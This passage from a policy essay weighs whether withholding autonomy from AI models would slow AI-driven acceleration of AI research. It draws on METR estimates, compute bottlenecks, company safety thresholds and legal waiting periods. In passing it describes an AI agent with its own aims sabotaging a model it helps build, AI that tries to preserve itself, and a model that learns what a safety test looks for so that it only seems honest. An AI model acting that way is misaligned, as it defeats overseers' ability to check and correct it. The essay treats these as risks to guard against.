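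The disagreement is partly about what "due to AI" means. If Anthropic bought more experiment compute because AI had made ideas easy to code, AI was the original cause of the whole 80%, though it could not have had that effect without the extra compute. Tadepalli's interpretation matters more for policy because it implies that limiting experiment compute would remove much of the speedup.

Compute growth also changes the labour uplift that a doubling requires. Under Greenblatt's formula, making software progress 2.5 times as fast requires an uplift of 5.3 if compute follows its old trend, but only 2.5 if compute rises in step with labour. If ideas get harder to find, as in the invented example, the second figure would rise to about 3 after half a year. A model that only advises is much more likely to provide an uplift of 3 than one of 10. A company that withheld autonomy could therefore make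 up for some of the lost speed by running more experiments, if it could get the chips.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, instead assumes that labour has accelerated but compute has not. He concludes that the strongest claims about compute bottlenecks must be wrong, since progress doubled anyway. If Tadepalli is right, the doubling is much weaker evidence against a bottleneck, because Anthropic may have avoided it by giving experiments more chips. Figures for Anthropic's experiment compute over the past two years would do much to settle which assumption is right.

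Davidson is more confident that AI will soon automate AI research than that progress will then keep accelerating. He thinks better models now clearly provide much more research labour, but compute could still become a bottleneck later. He adds that if the speedup came from something like reasoning training instead, improvements must have been easier to find than people thought, which would also strengthen the feedback loop.

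### Progress on problems that a computer can check

Salvaggio objects that the benchmarks behind METR's estimate contain only problems whose answers a computer can verify. Developers train models on that kind of problem, so scores can rise quickly without similar gains in the other abilities AI would need to improve itself. METR limits its claim to well-specified tasks and says the link to broader ability is uncertain, so the objection applies less to METR's estimate than to its use as a measure of general AI progress.

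Salvaggio cites a 2026 study in which models worked on research questions taken from unpublished conference papers. The researchers who wrote the papers graded the results. The models could handle the engineering but made poor use of feedback and kept pursuing approaches that had clearly failed.

METR's next set of tests found a similar gap. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues tested publicly available models on longer and more open-ended tasks than METR had used before. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), citing MIT Technology Review, reports that some abilities were still improving exponentially but that models were weaker at tasks requiring judgement. When models were asked to design new evaluations of AI models, METR's staff considered none of the designs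 useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

These judgement tasks matter a lot for non-autonomous models, because designing an evaluation is a typical request to an adviser and requires little action. The failures suggest that the public models of late 2026 still lacked much of the research taste needed to give valuable advice on expensive experiments. Anthropic's internal models may be better, but if they have the same weakness, Anthropic's speedup probably came mostly from turning people's ideas into working experiments faster. The researcher who no longer skipped experiments described this kind of speedup.

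The weakness in the study that Salvaggio cites matters less when people stay in charge. A researcher who asks a model for code can drop a failed approach after seeing the first results, even if the model would have pursued it for days.

### A doubling before full autonomy

METR reports that AI could not yet make major contributions entirely on its own to the parts of model training that matter most, where researchers described only "signs of life." If METR's other estimates are roughly right, AI progress can double while people still direct the most important work. A policy that restricted AI only once it could do research entirely by itself would come too late to prevent that.

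This does not show that advice alone would double the pace, because Anthropic's staff were using agents. Some of that help does not require autonomy. On request, a model can write code for an idea that used to take a day or two, and a fixed program can run the tests. Keeping dozens of experiments going at once would be harder, because a person would have to decide what each one should do next.

Nobody knows how much of the labour uplift Anthropic would lose, but Greenblatt's formula shows how much a given loss would matter. If software progress is now 2.5 times as fast as before, overall progress is twice as fast.

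| Labour uplift that remains without autonomy | Software pace | Overall pace |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| Half | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| A quarter | 1.2 | 1.1 |

These figures are for experiment compute at its present level. If Anthropic also halved its experiment compute because researchers had fewer ideas ready to test, the overall pace in the second row would fall from 1.5 to about 1.2.

Better models could make up for some of the loss. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot study in which participants had eight hours of their own working time to make a training script run faster. METR randomly gave them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times.

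On a task like this, a change of model could almost offset a halving of the labour uplift. Withholding autonomy might then only delay the speedup, by about one model generation. But the script had a clear score to improve, and Fable 5 may have helped partly because it needed less supervision. A model that could only answer questions would mostly lose that advantage.

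## What the evidence does to the case for withholding autonomy

Even a delay of one model generation might be worthwhile, depending on what the restriction is for. Supporters of withholding autonomy may want a model that can't pursue its own goals, human oversight of each step between a suggestion and its effect, or progress slow enough for safeguards to keep up. Faster research directly threatens the third aim, but it also affects the other two.

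### What a harmless adviser helps to build

Faster research doesn't give a model goals, so a non-autonomous model that is harmless when research goes at its normal pace is still harmless when research goes twice as fast. But its advice could help people build more capable agents. Developers can use one model as either an adviser or an agent, so a training method that improves advisers will usually improve agents too. A company that only asked its model questions could find such a method, and a competitor that learned of it could use it to train an agent. The company could also drop its own restriction later, and its first agent would then be more capable than it would have been without the model's advice.

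Bengio and colleagues warn that some people may deliberately release an AI that tries to preserve itself, either because they don't understand the risk or because they accept it. Faster research gives those people the means sooner, even if the model that helped with it is harmless.

Withholding autonomy still partly protects the research itself. An agent with its own aims could sabotage the model it was helping to build. A non-autonomous model has fewer chances to do so if people check its suggestions before using them.

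Checking gets harder as the work speeds up. When one software company doubled its output of code per developer, people reviewed a smaller share of the changes. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes Anthropic's warning to investors that it "may lose visibility across certain processes" as Claude accelerates its work. Both companies use agents. If a model only answers questions, researchers who fall behind can let the work wait, but they may be tempted to approve it without understanding it. A company could require whoever approves an experiment to explain what it does and why, which would limit the pace of research to how fast people can read.

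### Time to prepare

Faster AI progress leaves safeguards less time to catch up, whether the extra speed comes from agents or from advice. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that companies should improve their models more slowly so that risk prevention has time to keep up.

A modest difference in pace could matter a lot. Suppose a dangerous agent is eight years away at the normal pace. Safeguards against it need three years of safety research, then three years to pass laws and set up institutions, and AI doesn't shorten that second stage.

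| Pace of AI progress | Pace of safety research | Dangerous agent possible after | Safeguards ready after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | 8 years | 6 years |
| 1.5 times normal | 1.5 times normal | 5.3 years | 5 years |
| 1.5 times normal | 1.2 times normal | 5.3 years | 5.5 years |
| Twice normal | Twice normal | 4 years | 4.5 years |

The safeguards arrive about four months before the agent if everything goes 1.5 times as fast, but six months too late if everything goes twice as fast. A restriction that cut the pace from 2 to 1.5 would therefore help a lot here, even though progress would still be much faster than normal. Anthropic would slow down by about that much if it lost half of its labour uplift, according to the earlier calculation from Greenblatt's formula.

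### How company rules treat speed

According to Zinner, Anthropic's July 2026 safety policy has a threshold for automated AI research that the company can reach in two ways. It could have a model able to replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or the pace of progress could double. Anthropic compares the pace with what it would expect without much help from AI, and with the fastest progress it has sustained without such help. For the doubling to count, the automation of research or engineering must plausibly account for a substantial part of it, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

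The test for a doubled pace doesn't depend on whether the AI acts on its own. A propose-and-test loop that wrote faster training code could count, because it automates engineering. But two kinds of speedup from non-autonomous models might not count. A model that helped researchers choose better experiments could double the pace without automating much. And if required human steps held the pace steady at double, the trend would not suggest further acceleration, though in the invented example a steady doubling is enough to make the safeguards late.

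Anthropic's judgement changed quickly. In April 2026, it considered itself well short of a doubling. On November 6, Cotra concluded from METR's assessment that Anthropic had already crossed that threshold. Four days later, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

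Counting expected progress gives an earlier warning, because test scores show a speedup only after the research behind it has happened. If a company needed six months of scores to confirm a doubling in the pace of progress, it would by then have made a year's worth at the normal pace. Anthropic admits that it has previously noticed a significant acceleration only afterwards. But outsiders can't check its expectations, because Anthropic redacted METR's account of the forecasts for future models.

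Crossing the threshold doesn't oblige Anthropic to slow down. Its plans include recording critical AI development work, using AI to look for suspicious behaviour by people and AI systems, and testing its models' alignment more systematically. These measures improve oversight but don't directly give the rest of society more time.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind have also used both speed and automation in their thresholds. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework set the "Critical" level for AI self-improvement at either a superhuman research agent or several months of producing new generations of models five times as fast as in 2024. A model would reach the lower "High" level if it helped as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, which a non-autonomous model might do. Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework had one level for AI that substantially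 accelerated AI progress and another for AI that could fully automate the work of any Google team focused on improving AI.

A fivefold pace would be very hard to reach without autonomy. Under the earlier formula for the limit that human work sets, people's share of the original work would have to fall below 3%, compared with 19% for a doubling. An adviser could therefore double the pace of AI progress without coming near OpenAI's speed criterion. These levels may change, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI began revising the framework in August 2026.

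OpenAI has since called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, in *People must remain in control of the future* (November 2026). Such limits would cover AI advisers as well as agents.

### METR's case for watching acceleration

In May 2026, METR objected that Anthropic's February risk report had overlooked how much AI might speed up research before automating it fully. If METR is right, a company can't show it is safe just by showing that its AI can't replace researchers. METR accepted that the risk was very low, but would probably have disagreed if it had only had the report's evidence. It recommended that Anthropic report more leading indicators of AI progress.

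METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) covers the August report. METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it.

So METR could consider the current models fairly safe and still think the warning might be due. This distinction matters even more for a non-autonomous model. A company that tested only the model's own behaviour could find it safe in every test and miss that it was helping researchers build something more dangerous.

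### Human steps as a brake

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration at Anthropic over the next year. Requiring people to do some of the steps would create a bottleneck. In the earlier illustration, if people kept 30% of the original work, overall progress could reach at most about 1.6 times its normal pace, unless the model also improved their research judgement. Supporters of withholding autonomy can reasonably prefer that limit to no limit, even if it still allows faster progress than they would like.

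Human steps slow AI research only while the company keeps them in place, and it gains more from removing them as models improve. The company could also keep these steps in name only, by having people approve larger batches more quickly.

A fixed waiting period is harder to weaken over time. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposes legal speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait before a new frontier model can help improve the next one. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

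Suppose a company produces a better model every three months, and each model starts work on the next only after a waiting period. A 14-day wait would lengthen the cycle by about 15%, and a 90-day wait would roughly double it. If the cycle shrank to one month, the 14-day wait would lengthen it by almost half. In practice, researchers could keep using the older model during the wait, so the delay would be shorter. The same wait could apply to a model that only gives advice, since its help also arrives sooner when companies use it immediately.

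Competition makes any slowdown harder to sustain. Amodei thinks stopping AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because, in his view, authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, argue that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, which would have less capable models to learn from and worse algorithms to steal. This supports a rule covering every leading American company, because if only one withheld autonomy, Chinese companies could still copy the others.

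Letting AI act also takes compute for monitoring that an adviser mostly doesn't need. Constantin reports that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% to its use of compute. If that overhead applied to experiments, the same chips could run about 83% as many, and software progress would be about 8% slower by Greenblatt's formula. Avoiding this slowdown would offset a little of the speed that a company gives up by withholding autonomy.

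### Whether safety research would speed up too

Faster research would be less worrying if it also produced safeguards sooner. In *Building standards for the next phase of AI* (September 2026), OpenAI says it aims to build an automated AI researcher and work with it on alignment, the problem of making AI do what people intend. A non-autonomous model could also help by suggesting safety methods or finding flaws in them.

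AI has helped most where a computer can score the result, as it can in some safety research. For example, an attempt to get around a model's safeguards usually either works or doesn't, and Anthropic wants its internal testers to find more ways around its models' safeguards than participants in its bug-bounty programmes do. Fixes for known bad behaviour can also be scored, and Anthropic's automated researchers did much better than people at reducing deception.

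But a model can score well on a safety test without being safe. A model that stops lying in a test may have become honest, or it may have learned what the test looks for. Somebody has to design a test that can distinguish the two, and when models designed evaluations for METR's staff, the staff found none of them useful. Mistakes in safety research can also take longer to discover than mistakes in capabilities research. When a company trains a larger model, it will probably find out if a training method only appeared to make models more capable, but it might not find out that a method only appeared to make them safer until a model causes harm.

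In Anthropic's weak-to-strong project, for example, a high-scoring method brought no clear improvement in the company's own training system.

Safety research will therefore probably gain less than capability research from the same model, at least while models are much better at checkable problems than at judgement. In the invented example, if safety research goes only 1.2 times as fast while AI progress goes 1.5 times as fast, the safeguards arrive two months late instead of four months early. A company could try to correct this by giving safety researchers more of its chips and staff.

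One safety use of an advisory AI doesn't depend on faster research. Bengio and colleagues want a Scientist AI to estimate the probability that each action an agent proposes would cause harm, and to block the actions that are too risky. This would make other AI safer, but only where developers chose to use it.

### Limits that could accompany the restriction

A company or government that cared about the pace of AI research would need more than a ban on autonomy. The most direct addition is a limit on experiment compute, which Tadepalli favours because extra compute may explain much of Anthropic's acceleration.

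Suppose advice from AI gives researchers a labour uplift of 3. By Greenblatt's formula, software progress would then be 1.83 times as fast as normal if experiment compute followed its usual trend. Halving that compute would reduce the pace to 1.34 times normal, and cutting it to about a quarter would cancel the speedup. Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year and reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You). If experiment compute normally grew at that rate, freezing it for one year would leave the company with about a quarter of what it would otherwise have had.

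*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) also gives compute a large role. In its model, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the length of tasks that AI can complete. But the model assumes that a software intelligence explosion won't happen, so it can't show that a compute limit would prevent one.

Such a limit would have large drawbacks. Companies would give up improvements that make AI cheaper and more useful as well as ones that make it dangerous, although they could rent the spare chips to customers. Safety experiments need chips too, so a regulator would have to exempt them and check that companies didn't relabel capability research as safety research. A good AI adviser would also help researchers learn more from the experiments they could still run.

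A limit on internal use would instead let models help with safety research and ordinary products but not with making the next model more capable. If this removed the whole labour uplift of 3 from capability research, overall progress would fall from about 1.55 times normal to normal. The limit would be hard to apply because a researcher who asks why a training run is unstable may be working on safety, capability or both, and the model's answer would be the same. To enforce the limit, a company would have to keep records of what its staff asked and let someone inspect them, which would take time and expose confidential work.

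Waiting periods are a milder version of this limit. Anthropic also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading when it announced these steps, according to Parekh, so investors don't seem to have minded much. But one morning's trading is weak evidence of how they would react to a 90-day wait or a permanent ban.

Setting any of these limits sensibly requires measuring the progress multiplier. The staff time costs little compared with training models, since METR's assessment at Anthropic took about half a person-year. The bigger drawback for a company is revealing secrets that might help competitors. Anthropic has proposed that AI companies publish how much of their research AI does, how well people oversee agents, and how they divide up their compute. A company would still have to measure how fast its models were improving. Embedded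 evaluators could see the details without publishing them, though the public would then have to trust their conclusions.

A limit on the pace would also require more precise measurement than anyone has managed yet. METR's estimates for Anthropic ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on the method, so a regulator enforcing a limit of 1.5 times could not tell from the test scores alone whether Anthropic had broken it.
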